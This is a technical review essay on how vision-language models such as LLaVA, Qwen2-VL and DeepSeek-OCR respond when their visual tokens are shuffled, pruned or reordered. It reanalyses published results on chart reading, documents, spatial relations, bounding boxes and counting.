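Even LLaVA-1.5's small loss on ChartQA, 2.84 points or 71 of the usual test set's 2,500 questions, is too large to be noise. The paired confidence interval would be widest if the model answered no question correctly in both runs, and it would still range from a loss of 0.7 points to 5.0.

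LLaVA-OneVision also lost 5 to 10 points on several benchmarks where LLaVA-NeXT lost almost nothing. The difference may be partly due to LLaVA-OneVision's larger number of visual tokens, which Lee and colleagues point to, or to how it divides large images.

Lee and colleagues ran five experiments but do not report the spread, and the shuffled scores in their table probably come from a single run rather than an average. All three shuffled MMVP scores correspond to whole numbers of pairs, and all three shuffled MMStar scores correspond to whole numbers of that benchmark's 1,500 questions. Averages of five differing runs would fit this pattern by chance only about once in 15,000 cases.

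LLaVA-NeXT's scores on AI2D and SQA-IMG are also identical before and after the shuffle. If 100 answers had changed between right and wrong on each benchmark, with gains and losses equally likely, the chance of both scores staying the same would be less than 1%. Either the shuffle changed very few answers on these benchmarks or the table contains an error. Counts of changed answers would show which explanation is right.

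### How the averages hide the charts

Lee and colleagues describe the losses of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT as within 0–2%, based on averages over all ten benchmarks. These averages are flawed because MME's score is a sum of points, and they treat a change of one MME point as equal to a change of one percentage point on any other benchmark.

| Mean change over | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision |
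|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks, as reported | −0.59 or −0.19 | −2.71 | −9.40 |
| Ten benchmarks, recomputed | +1.53 | −2.71 | −9.40 |
| Nine benchmarks, without MME | −1.02 | −4.76 | −8.42 |
| Seven benchmarks, also without ChartQA and MathVista | −0.41 | −0.15 | −4.61 |

LLaVA-NeXT gained 15.77 points on MME, less than 1% of that benchmark's scale, but because the average uses raw points, this gain cancelled half of the model's 31.51-point loss on ChartQA. The same problem makes LLaVA-OneVision's average loss look larger than it was. For LLaVA-1.5, the paper gives an average drop of 0.59 in its table and 0.19 in its text, but neither figure follows from the scores. The method that reproduces the averages for the other two models gives a gain of 1.53.

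Leaving out MME corrects the average, but a single average still can't describe these results. In LLaVA-NeXT, ChartQA alone accounts for about three quarters of the net loss on the nine remaining benchmarks. Without ChartQA and MathVista, the average loss is 0.15 points, which would suggest that the model is almost invariant to token order. The conclusion about this model therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

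### What a weak reader has to lose

Shuffling the visual tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5's ChartQA score by only 2.84 points. This is a floor effect, because the model could barely read charts to begin with and its original score was just 16.92. The loss was 17% of the original score for LLaVA-1.5, 48% for LLaVA-NeXT and 38% for LLaVA-OneVision.

Another experiment in the same study gives a rough lower bound for scores on MathVista and MMVP. Lee and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision describe each picture, then had an image generator draw a new one from the description. The generated charts were distorted and lacked the detailed numbers, so a model could no longer read the answer from them.

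| | MathVista: original, shuffled, synthetic | MMVP: original, shuffled, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7, 21.2, 22.9 | 34.7, 36.0, 20.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 32.0, 21.7, 27.7 | 36.7, 37.3, 16.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 61.8, 53.5, 37.0 | 60.7, 59.3, 37.3 |

With synthetic pictures, LLaVA-1.5 lost only 1.8 points on MathVista. Many of the answers it still got right were "No" or "1", and many of the questions asked for the smallest value, for which "1" is a reasonable guess. LLaVA-1.5 answered "1" to 81% of the free-form questions, LLaVA-NeXT to 50% and LLaVA-OneVision to 12%. Most of LLaVA-1.5's MathVista score is therefore weak evidence of its ability to read a chart, whether or not the image tokens are shuffled.

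LLaVA-NeXT scored lower with the real picture in shuffled order (21.7) than with a made-up picture in the normal order (27.7). Lost chart information can't explain the whole drop, because the made-up picture lacked that information too. The unfamiliar order may have disrupted the model's answers more generally, including its lucky guesses. LLaVA-1.5 shows the same pattern, but its 1.7-point difference could be noise.

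LLaVA-OneVision allows the cleanest comparison, since a synthetic picture cost it about the same on both benchmarks, 24.8 points on MathVista and 23.3 on MMVP. The shuffle took away 8.3 points on MathVista, a third of that amount, but only 1.3 on MMVP. Both benchmarks clearly needed the picture, so a floor effect can't explain why only one of them was sensitive to token order. (The synthetic MMVP pictures resembled their originals more closely, so the real picture may be worth even more there than 23.3 points.)

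### Scrambled pictures and a "global" reading

Lee and colleagues ran their separate image scramble, with grids of 2 to 14 pieces per side, on MMVP, MM-Vet, MathVista and AI2D. They describe LLaVA-OneVision as sensitive to the scramble on MathVista and AI2D, where charts, diagrams and screenshots lose their numerical content when cut up. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT were largely insensitive and lost little on MathVista.

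That insensitivity is weak evidence of robustness, because both models also did nearly as well with synthetic pictures. Scrambling the picture lowered LLaVA-NeXT's MathVista score only slightly, but shuffling the tokens lowered it by 10.3 points, possibly because only the token shuffle makes cues from the slots conflict with cues from the tokens' content.

Lee and colleagues conclude from their token shuffle that the models interpret images "in a global manner". They had first given LLaVA-1.5 only one group of neighbouring tokens at a time. Scores on MMStar and MME varied by group and were highest for central groups, so the researchers infer that each token mainly holds local information and that the model pools it regardless of order. They suspect this happens because the training signal comes mainly from the text of the answer.

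This account fits the MMVP and Q-Bench results well, but not the ChartQA results, where pooling the same pieces in a different order lowered the newer models' scores by 32 to 35 points. The AI2D results are inconclusive because models still answered some questions with 50–70% of the patches blacked out. Lee and colleagues suggest that a preference for certain options may partly explain this, since the questions are multiple choice.

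### Why reading should depend on order

Suppose the number 1948 is printed 28 pixels wide on a chart and fills two of LLaVA-1.5's patches, "19" and "48". If the language model infers each patch's location from its token's position in the sequence, swapping the two tokens means the number becomes 4819. A cup that fills two patches is still a cup after the same swap. Text depends on the order of letters in a word, words in a line and lines on a page, so shuffling has more chances to cause an error when the text is longer. Chart questions often add another requirement, such as matching a label to the bar above it.

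Order matters when tokens carry no location of their own, as in language models that read plain text. *Analyzing the Efficacy of an LLM-Only Approach for Image-based Document Question Answering* (2023) tested models that received only the words that text-recognition software had extracted from a page. Shuffling those words lowered performance most on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, even though the models had been fine-tuned on shuffled text. The performance gap between normal and random order was larger for datasets with longer texts.

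Shuffling may affect visual tokens less because the encoder can combine the letters of a short word into one vector before the shuffle, and each vector may also contain its location in the image. This could be why LLaVA-OneVision still answered 58% of the chart questions correctly with its visual tokens in random order.

In models built for documents, a single token can cover text from several lines. DeepSeek-OCR turns a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 256 tokens, so a page with 5,000 characters has about 20 characters per token. If each line is twice as high as a character is wide, a token covers roughly six characters on each of three lines. Raster order therefore differs slightly from reading order even before the tokens are shuffled, and the model has to use each token's content to separate the lines within it.

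Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, show that DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy can depend heavily on where the patch borders fall. They gave the model increasingly long texts and measured the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the correct text, scaled by length. The model transcribed short texts almost perfectly. At intermediate lengths, errors varied greatly between pages of similar length. The researchers then shifted these pages in steps of 2 pixels, across the width of one 16-pixel patch, and kept the best result for each page. The edit distance fell below 0.05 for nearly all of them. The researchers attribute the errors to characters split by the patch grid. Shifting the pages did not help with much longer texts.

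Some developers already arrange tokens with reading order in mind. *TextHawk2* (2024) describes a model that cuts a page into tiles, then puts the tokens back in line-by-line order across the whole page, on the grounds that tile-by-tile order impairs document understanding.

### Document benchmarks remain untested

There appears to be no published test that fully shuffles or reverses visual tokens on DocVQA, TextVQA or OCRBench, three standard benchmarks for reading text in images. Given the ChartQA results, a large drop in performance on these benchmarks is plausible.

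The closest comparison comes from *AnchorPrune* (Oh and Kim, 2026), a method that saves computation by keeping only the most useful visual tokens. Oh and Kim kept 64 tokens, apparently from LLaVA-1.5's 576, and presented the same 64 either in the order the method selected them or in raster order.

| | Selection order | Raster order |
|---|---|---|
| MME, text-reading part | 132.5 | 140.0 |
| OCRBench | 26.9 | 28.9 |
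| TextVQA | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Raster order did better on all three, but the differences are small. A single question can account for the gain of 7.5 on MME. That part has only 20 pictures with two questions each, and its score is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of pictures with both answers correct, so one more correct answer can add 2.5 points to the first percentage and 5 to the second. On OCRBench, raster order got 20 more of the 1,000 questions right. That gain is statistically significant only if fewer than about 100 answers changed between right and wrong, and Oh and Kim don't give that count.

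Selection order is also unusual because it starts with the tokens that the method ranks as most relevant to the question, which puts them farthest from the question in the sequence. Both versions also leave out most of the page. The comparison suggests that order matters somewhat for reading, but it can't show how much a full shuffle would reduce performance.

Fully reversing the token order would be more informative on text. If the word STOP fills four tokens, one letter each, a model that gets the letter order from the tokens' positions in the sequence should read POTS after the reversal, while a model that gets it from the tokens' content should still read STOP.

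Arabic text is a partial substitute for a test that reverses token order, because it runs from right to left and raster order therefore presents each line's tokens in reverse reading order. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models on printed Arabic lines and found median character error rates between 10.5% and 20.8%. A backbone can evidently learn to read text that runs opposite to its token order. But these models had the chance to learn this in training, whereas a reversal at inference would be new to them.

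When Abhinandan and colleagues reversed the token order of the second copy of the image in Qwen3-VL, the group score on Winoground, a benchmark for matching captions to pictures, rose from 0.403 to 0.410. The first copy stayed in its normal order and Winoground isn't a reading test, so the result is only weak evidence about documents.

### A model that learns its own order

DeepSeek-OCR 2, released in January 2026, does not feed visual tokens to its decoder (the language backbone) in raster order. In *DeepSeek-OCR 2*, Wei, Sun and Li (2026) argue that a fixed scan from top left to bottom right works poorly for complex layouts, because people read columns, tables and forms in an order that depends on the content.

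The model first compresses the page into visual tokens, 256 for a view of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The second part of the encoder is a small language model, which receives the visual tokens followed by an equal number of learned vectors called causal flow queries. The visual tokens can all attend to one another. Each query can attend to all the visual tokens and to earlier queries, but not to later ones. Only the outputs of the queries go on to the decoder, so even the first output can include information from anywhere on the page.

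Wei and colleagues tested the model on OmniDocBench, a set of 1,355 pages in Chinese and English. The overall score rose from 87.36 for the original DeepSeek-OCR to 91.09. The edit distance for reading order, which compares the order of the output with the correct order, fell from 0.085 to 0.057. The gains varied by type of document:

| Document type | Reading-order distance, DeepSeek-OCR | Reading-order distance, DeepSeek-OCR 2 |
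|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| Colourful textbooks | 0.125 | 0.066 |
| Exam papers | 0.083 | 0.048 |
| Newspapers | 0.217 | 0.176 |
| Magazines | 0.101 | 0.100 |

These results show that a decoder can read documents very well without receiving its tokens in raster order, but they don't show that learned order caused the improvement. The new encoder also replaced a 300-million-parameter CLIP module with a 500-million-parameter language model, and the training data changed slightly. The edit distance for text fell by 34%, about as much as the distance for reading order (33%), so the gain was not specific to order. Magazines barely improved, although their irregular layouts should have benefited from a flexible order.

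A model can get a good result without a learned order. In the same comparison, dots.ocr, another end-to-end model, reached a reading-order distance of 0.053 without one, though it used more than 6,000 visual tokens per page, compared with at most 1,120 for the model with a learned order.

"Reordering" is also a loose description of what the queries do. Each output mixes information from many visual tokens, so the outputs aren't a permutation of the original tokens. Wei and colleagues don't report a test in which they shuffle the outputs before the decoder. Such a test would show whether the decoder depends on the learned order.

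### Changing the words on the page

Several studies shuffle words or letters before printing them in an image. This tests whether a model reads the printed text or guesses it from its knowledge of language, while a token shuffle tests whether the model depends on token order. Suppose a page reads "the dog bit the man". Shuffling the image tokens doesn't change the picture, so the correct transcription is still "the dog bit the man". If the words are shuffled before printing and the page reads "man the bit dog the", the tokens arrive in raster order and the correct transcription is "man the bit dog the". A model that writes "the dog bit the man" for this page has guessed.

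Karamolegkou and colleagues printed such altered texts in Ancient Greek and Arabic. In the strongest version, they shuffled all the words in each sentence or mixed the letters across words. They compared the five vision-language models with two traditional recognition programs per language, measuring how much altering a text changed each system's character error rate. The table gives the range of the median changes, in percentage points.

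| Alteration | Vision-language models | Traditional programs |
|---|---|---|
| Word order, Greek | +0.17 to +0.62 | −0.01 to +0.05 |
| Word order, Arabic | 0.00 to +1.65 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| Letters, Greek | +12.61 to +42.45 | +2.79 to +6.05 |
| Letters, Arabic | +10.55 to +26.24 | +2.53 to +5.65 |

The models copied text with shuffled words almost as accurately as normal text, but had great trouble with scrambled letters. The researchers leave open whether the models turned the nonsense into real words or found unfamiliar letter sequences hard to read. Neither result shows whether the models need their visual tokens in order.

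*MinerU-Diffusion* (2026) got a different result with English documents. It shuffled a growing share of the words on 112 pages, and models that write one token at a time got steadily and sharply worse. The models may be better at English than Ancient Greek and so more likely to guess, but the two studies also used different models and pages.

Guessing seems to matter most when visual detail is scarce. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) altered letters in 5% or 10% of the words on a page and found that DeepSeek-OCR's performance dropped most in the modes with the strongest compression. Shuffling all the letters of a word lowered performance more than swapping two of them. When the text contained no meaningful words, precision in the smallest mode fell to 19.84%.

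Guessing could also distort a token-shuffle test on documents. If the shuffle scrambles an ordinary sentence, a model may use its knowledge of language to put the pieces back in a plausible order, and the score would then overstate its tolerance for shuffled tokens. Random codes and numbers avoid this problem, because knowledge of language doesn't help a model choose between 1948 and 4819. For longer texts, the experimenter could join randomly chosen passages, as Zhuang and colleagues did to limit guessing, although words within each passage would remain predictable. Running the same shuffle on ordinary sentences and random strings would show how much of the apparent robustness comes from guessing.

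## Results on spatial relations, counting and object location

Benchmarks often group three abilities together as spatial understanding, although shuffling the image tokens should affect each of them differently. Naming a relation, such as whether a cup is left of a plate, requires only the order of two locations along one axis. Counting cups doesn't require their exact locations, but it does require identifying which tokens belong to the same cup. Giving a cup's coordinates requires identifying where the cup begins and ends within the whole picture. The evidence that token order matters is strong for coordinates, mixed for relations and almost non-existent for counting.

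### Relations

A model that uses token order to tell left from right should fall to about 50% on two-option relation questions after a full shuffle. LLaVA-1.5's score on CV-Bench 2D changed by only 0.33 points, but this is weak evidence that the model doesn't use token order, because its score was only 56.59 to begin with. *GT-VLM* (2026) reports 82.64 for a recent model.

If LLaVA-1.5 had guessed on all 650 relation questions and answered 62% of the 788 counting questions correctly, its score would have been

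(0.50 × 650 + 0.62 × 788) / 1,438 ≈ 56.6%

In that case the relation score was already at chance, and a shuffle couldn't have lowered it. If the model had instead answered 65% of the relation questions and half of the counting questions correctly, the total would have been nearly the same, but a fall to chance on relations would have cost almost 7 points overall. The small change rules out such a fall unless counting improved by a similar amount. Without separate scores we can't tell which case applies. (The official score is the average of the accuracies on two image collections, so these figures are approximate.)

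Some of the counting questions don't require counting either. *Cambrian-1* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, included questions whose correct answer is zero, which require only checking whether an object is present.

Cui and colleagues report a sharp drop for LLaVA-1.5 on the synthetic 2DS questions, but these questions have a similar problem. The model was already poor at relative position before any shuffle, so its score had more room to fall on questions about absolute position, such as "What color is at the bottom of the image?" The drop may therefore reflect difficulty locating one object more than difficulty comparing the positions of two.

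Newer models score much higher on spatial relations, so they have more room to fall. But neither shuffling the position IDs nor mirroring the token order made the Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy on relations collapse.

### Coordinates and misaligned position IDs

The clearest evidence that LLaVA-1.5 uses position IDs comes from research on token pruning, which discards some visual tokens to save computation. In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept half of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens. The model's GQA score fell only from 61.93 to 60.43, but its accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 56.14% to 15.34%. In RefCOCO, the model reads a description of one object in a photograph and has to output a box around it.

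They trace most of the loss to position IDs that no longer match the tokens, and distinguish two kinds of misalignment. Take five tokens, A to E, with IDs 1 to 5. Pruning methods usually rank tokens by a score and may pass them on in that order, for example D, B, A, E, C. If the software then numbers them from 1 to 5, D gets A's old ID and A gets C's. This is a permuted misalignment, equivalent to an ordinary token shuffle. A shifted misalignment occurs if the method instead removes A and B and keeps the rest in order, so that C, D and E get IDs 1, 2 and 3 instead of 3, 4 and 5.

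To separate these effects from the loss of content, Chien and colleagues created each misalignment in LLaVA without removing any tokens. Both misalignments clearly lowered accuracy on RefCOCO but had little effect on GQA.

Their repair, called GAP, gives each surviving token the ID it had before pruning. It needs no training or extra memory. With half of the tokens pruned, it raised LLaVA-1.5's RefCOCO accuracy from 15.34% to 51.42%, and its GQA score from 60.43 to 61.44. The next table shows RefCOCO accuracy without and with the repair for four ways of choosing which half to keep. It also covers MiniGPTv2 and Shikra, two other open models that are good at locating objects.

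| Tokens kept | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPTv2 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no pruning) | 56.14 | 88.69 | 87.65 |
| Half, most similar to the encoder's summary token | 15.34 → 51.42 | 2.73 → 68.91 | 9.40 → 49.33 |
| Half, most similar to the text | 9.23 → 37.61 | 5.41 → 77.79 | 7.62 → 80.51 |
| Half, at random | 9.25 → 44.99 | 3.98 → 79.72 | 9.48 → 79.01 |
| Half, at regular intervals | 7.83 → 47.08 | 3.03 → 59.10 | 7.83 → 80.13 |

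Random pruning comes closest to a token shuffle because it ranks tokens by a random score, so the half it keeps should be in random order. LLaVA-1.5 lost 47 points in total, and restoring the IDs recovered 36 of them. The missing tokens probably account for most of the other 11.

Keeping tokens at regular intervals preserves raster order but produced LLaVA-1.5's lowest score, because the kept tokens move to slots that normally belong to other parts of the grid. If the method keeps every second token of the 24 by 24 grid, the token in row 20, column 20 moves from slot 500 to slot 250, which normally belongs to row 10, column 10. The token directly below it, in row 21, moves from slot 524 to slot 262, which normally belongs to row 10, column 22. An object near the lower right corner therefore gets position IDs from the middle of the picture, with alternate rows about half a picture width apart.

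This case also separates the effect of the position IDs from that of the causal mask. The surviving tokens keep their order, so each one can attend to the same surviving tokens with or without the repair. The 39-point gain must therefore come from the position IDs, which means that preserving token order is not enough if the IDs have the wrong values.

Running MiniGPTv2 with 99% of its visual tokens is almost a pure test of order. The model normally receives 256 tokens, so at most three are missing, but the rest presumably arrive in order of their scores. Accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 87.35% to 18.58%, while the GQA score fell only from 59.6 to 58.77. A general benchmark like GQA can therefore reveal little about whether a backbone uses its position IDs.

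The loss varied between models. With half the tokens and no repair, LLaVA-1.5 kept 27% of its original accuracy across RefCOCO and two related benchmarks. Two later LLaVA models, which divide large images into tiles, kept 56% and 63%.

### Why boxes are less forgiving

A relation question has few possible answers, and a model can answer correctly even if it locates both objects somewhat inaccurately. If the cup is in column 4 and the plate in column 17, the model could misplace each by six columns without reversing their order.

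A predicted box usually counts as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. This is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the predicted box has the right size but is too far to one side by a distance d, and the true box has width w. Then

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

which is at least 0.5 only if d is no more than a third of w. For an object six patches wide in LLaVA-1.5, the box can be off by two patches. If it is also too high or too low by the same fraction of its height, the limit falls to about 18%, or roughly one patch. A full shuffle moves the average token 192 slots, which is eight rows of the grid.

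The encoder may also preserve coarse location better than exact location. A model could then name spatial relations from the tokens' content but would still need the IDs to give a precise bounding box. Chien and colleagues argue that most of the location information in LLaVA's encoder fades before the layer that supplies the visual tokens.

LLaVA-1.5's severe losses on RefCOCO are strong evidence that it doesn't treat an image as a bag of tokens. Misplacing tokens hardly affects the same model's accuracy on GQA, so the difference must come from what the two tasks require. The RefCOCO result doesn't imply that relation questions depend on position IDs as much as RefCOCO does.

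### Pruning is not a pure test of order

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Nüwa* that position IDs matter for boxes, but their results also show that the IDs explain only part of the accuracy lost when tokens are removed. They reduced LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens to 128 and measured accuracy on a RefCOCO test set, where the full model scored 58.30%. With VisionZip, which numbers the surviving tokens consecutively, the reduced model scored 4.49%. Spreading the IDs over the original range raised this to 21.39% and improved the GQA score by only 0.9 points.

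FastV, another pruning method, keeps the original IDs, but its accuracy still fell to 10.34%. Spreading its IDs evenly raised accuracy only slightly, to 13.41%. Averaging neighbouring tokens, a much simpler method, reached 23.01%. Correct IDs therefore don't prevent a large loss when few tokens remain. Whether those tokens cover the whole picture also seems to matter.

An example in *Where and How to Prune* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same conclusion, though it involves only one picture. A Qwen model correctly described a rectangle as on the right side of the image, but answered "upper left corner" after the researchers removed the background tokens. They argue that this can happen even if the remaining tokens keep their position IDs, because RoPE encodes only differences between positions and the background provides reference points. This may not be the whole explanation,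 since the question's tokens could also serve as reference points.

A full shuffle keeps all the background tokens, so it has neither problem. The better evidence about order comes from the runs in which Chien and colleagues removed no tokens, and from comparisons of the same pruning method with and without correct IDs.

### Random order in three-dimensional scenes

*Pts3D-LLM*, also from June 2025, presents a model that answers questions about rooms, describes objects in them and picks out objects from a description. In its video-based version, the backbone receives 6,272 visual tokens from 32 views of a room. The overall score averages several benchmarks and is scaled so that an earlier model, Video-3D LLM, scores 100. The model scored 101.1 with the usual patch order and 97.0 with a new random order at every forward pass.

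Both figures are averages over five random seeds, with spreads of 0.56 and 0.70. If these are standard deviations, the difference of 4.1 points is about ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

Unlike an inference-only shuffle, shuffling on "every forward pass" presumably includes training, so the model had a chance to adapt, and unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation for the drop in performance. But because the order kept changing, the model could never learn which part of the image each slot stood for.

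The tokens also contain more location information than in LLaVA-1.5, because the model adds a code for each patch's location in the room before the tokens enter the backbone. Shuffling the tokens left this code intact, which may be why the loss was moderate. However, a full shuffle mixes patches from all 32 views, so the tokens are no longer grouped by view. Part of the loss may therefore be unrelated to the layout of any single image.

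Finally, the model picks from objects proposed by other software instead of writing coordinates. This may explain why the score for picking out objects fell least, from 102.8 to 99.4, while the score for describing objects fell from 98.8 to 93.5. Choosing from a list is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to drawing a box, so the small loss doesn't conflict with the RefCOCO results.

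### Adding a two-dimensional position code

If models confuse left and right because the backbone receives the image as a one-dimensional sequence, giving the backbone row and column numbers should help. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* by training eight versions of LLaVA-1.5, using four vision encoders, each with and without a two-dimensional form of RoPE. They kept the backbone and training data the same. CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 learned mainly by matching pictures with text, while AIMv2 learned by generating content.

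The tests included VSR, in which the model judges whether a statement about a spatial relation is true, and two counting benchmarks, TallyQA and CountBenchQA. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first without and then with the two-dimensional code.

| Encoder | VSR (relations) | CV-Bench 2D (relations and counting) | TallyQA (counting) | CountBenchQA (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 → 57.2 | 49.0 → 44.3 | 70.7 → 65.4 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
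| SigLIP | 54.9 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 67.2 → 61.6 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 68.4 → 64.6 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 71.0 → 69.0 | 73.9 → 71.9 |

With every encoder, the two-dimensional code raised the relation score and lowered both counting scores. This is a good reason to report the two abilities separately. On CV-Bench 2D, which combines them, three of the four models got worse, and any improvement on relations would not be visible in the overall score.

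The gains on relations are small. On VSR, the gain with CLIP is only 17 correct answers out of 1,222. Guessing would give about 50%, so even the best of the eight versions, at 60.3%, is poor at naming relations. Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.1% in the same study.

Changing the encoder had a much larger effect on one of the counting tests. Replacing CLIP with AIMv2, while keeping the same position code, raised CountBenchQA from 46.8% to 73.9% but raised VSR by less than half a point.

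These numbers warrant caution. The CLIP version scored only 33.2 on GQA, against about 61 for the original LLaVA-1.5, so something in the training or scoring made it much weaker. The researchers trained all versions on 256-by-256-pixel images and report no repeated runs. They also call AIMv2 the best LLaVA version on CV-Bench 2D, although their table gives CLIP a higher score. They don't know why the new position code sometimes hurts performance, but suggest that it may conflict with the backbone's own position encoding. Because the experiment didn't permute any tokens, it shows what a model can learn from an additional position code, but not how much the original LLaVA-1.5 depends on token order.

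### Counting

In the simplest case, a shuffle shouldn't affect counting at all. Suppose every object fills exactly one token, and let f(z) be 1 if token z shows an object of the right kind and 0 otherwise. The count is the sum of f over all tokens. For any permutation π,

f(z_π(1)) + … + f(z_π(N)) = f(z₁) + … + f(z_N)

because a shuffle only changes the order of the terms.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board, with each stone the size of one patch. A simple classifier could tell from each visual token whether it showed a black stone. When the researchers masked between one and five of the tokens that did, the model's answer fell by exactly that number, as a sum over a set of tokens would. They didn't shuffle the tokens, so the model could still have used their order.

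Real objects usually cover several tokens. If 18 tokens show parts of cats, there could be two cats of nine tokens each or three cats of six. A model can't tell these cases apart using only the information that each token shows "cat". To count the cats, it has to group the tokens by animal, and one way to do this is to check which tokens are neighbours. In raster order, position IDs provide that information. After a full shuffle, fewer than 1% of neighbouring patches are still neighbours according to their IDs, so the model may no longer be able to group the same tokens into objects.

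The encoder may already have partly grouped the tokens by object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that encoders represent whether two patches belong to the same object, and that a classifier can reliably read this from the patches' vectors. Shuffling the tokens leaves these vectors unchanged, so a backbone that uses this information could still group the tokens correctly.

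However, the signal is weakest in the cases where counting depends on it most. Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that it fades as the distance between two patches of an object grows, so it is weaker for large objects. It also separates objects of the same class, such as two cats, less reliably than objects of different classes, such as a cat and a dog. These patterns appeared with CLIP, the type of encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, and on ADE20K and COCO, the sources of CV-Bench's 2D pictures. Shuffling should therefore do the most harm when a picture contains several large objects of the same kind, and little or none when each object fits into one token.

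The order experiments in *Pts3D-LLM* offer indirect support. Another version of the model uses 4,096 points sampled from the room, and the researchers could order its tokens freely. Grouping the tokens by object gave an overall score of 100.5, compared with 98.9 for patch order and 94.3 for random order. Keeping an object's tokens together may help the backbone describe it. But the grouping relied on boxes from an object detector, which adds information, and it also moved the objects' tokens to the end of the sequence.

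No published test appears to report counting separately under a token shuffle. The nearest result is the CV-Bench 2D score, which combines counting and relations. Cui and colleagues found large losses on counting when they mirrored the encoder's position code, but that edit changed the visual tokens themselves.

A simple, direct test would be to draw the same number of identical discs in two sizes, one token each and 3 by 3 tokens each, and shuffle the visual tokens in both cases. If accuracy falls only for the large discs, the model probably uses token order to join tokens into objects. Each image should contain only a few discs. Pang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy dropped quickly above five stones, although its encoder still represented the correct number almost perfectly. With more than five objects, the model would make too many errors before the shuffle for the test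 to show much.

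## How model design changes order sensitivity

LLaVA-1.5 gives its backbone one token per patch, numbers the tokens in a single sequence and lets each attend only to earlier ones. Many newer models differ in at least one of these respects. The same shuffling code then disturbs different things in different models, so their results may not be comparable.

### Connectors

LLaVA-1.5's connector changes what the vectors contain. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, trained simple classifiers to name what each patch shows, and the classifiers did worse on the connector's output than on its input. But the connector processes each token separately, so each output token still corresponds to one place in the grid, and flips, reversals and block shuffles still rearrange those places as intended.

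The Qwen models merge neighbouring patches. *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, whose second version reuses the Qwen2-VL encoder, describes the first step: the vectors of a 2 by 2 block, with 1,280 numbers each, form one vector of 5,120 numbers. A small network then turns this into a visual token. Leaving out a constant, its first layer computes

z = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + W₄x₄

The top-left patch always goes through W₁ and the top-right patch through W₂, so swapping them changes z. The token can therefore preserve the arrangement of patches inside its block, and shuffling the tokens later doesn't change it. Averaging the four vectors, as Qi and colleagues did when they retrained LLaVA-1.5 with fewer tokens, weights them equally and so loses their arrangement, except for any location information already in the vectors.

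Shuffling merged tokens moves whole 2 by 2 blocks of patches. On a grid of 24 by 24 patches, this keeps about 52% of neighbouring patches together, compared with 0.7% after a full shuffle in LLaVA-1.5. The number 1948, which filled two of LLaVA-1.5's patches in the earlier example, may fit into one merged token, in which case no shuffle can turn it into 4819. If a Qwen model loses less on text than LLaVA-1.5, the reason may simply be that its tokens are larger. Moving whole 2 by 2 blocks in LLaVA-1.5 as well would make the comparison fairer.

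Resolution can reverse this advantage. In a sample of prompts from NaturalBench, a set of questions about similar-looking pictures, Abhinandan and colleagues counted an average of 2,305 visual tokens per image in Qwen3-VL, four times as many as in LLaVA-1.5. An object can then cover more tokens despite the merging, so reporting the size of objects and letters in tokens as well as pixels is useful.

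Other connectors use learned queries and produce tokens with no fixed place in the grid. For example, the Q-Former in BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language model, has a fixed set of learned query vectors, each of which can draw on every patch. In the simplest form, each query combines the patches without regard to their order, so shuffling the patch vectors before the connector doesn't change its output unless the connector adds its own position code. Without that code, the test would show perfect invariance even if the model's backbone depended heavily on order.

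Shuffling the connector's outputs tests whether the backbone relies on which query occupies which slot. It might, because slot 5 always holds the output of query 5, whatever the picture, and training may have given that query a particular role. A drop in accuracy would not show whether the backbone uses left-right order, and a horizontal flip is undefined because the queries have no rows or columns. The same applies to the causal flow queries in DeepSeek-OCR 2, except that their order already matters inside the encoder, where each query can attend to earlier ones.

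Row separators preserve the grid of image tokens but change the tokens' position numbers. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that adds a separator after every row and numbers all tokens consecutively. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 16 rows of 16 tokens and takes up 272 positions including separators, so vertical neighbours are 17 positions apart. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, they are 65 positions apart.

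### Two effects of M-RoPE

With M-RoPE, shuffling position IDs could hurt a model through attention between patches or through attention from words to patches. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues removed the height and width coordinates from only the first type of attention, only the second, both, or neither.

To remove them, they gave every visual token the same neutral coordinates. In the earlier Qwen2-VL example, the visual token in row 5, column 3 has coordinates (10, 15, 13) and the first word after the image has (22, 22, 22), so the offset from the word to the token is (−12, −7, −9). If every visual token has coordinates (10, 10, 10), the offset is (−12, −12, −12) for all of them. This resembles the offset between two words, so it should be fairly close to those in the backbone's training.

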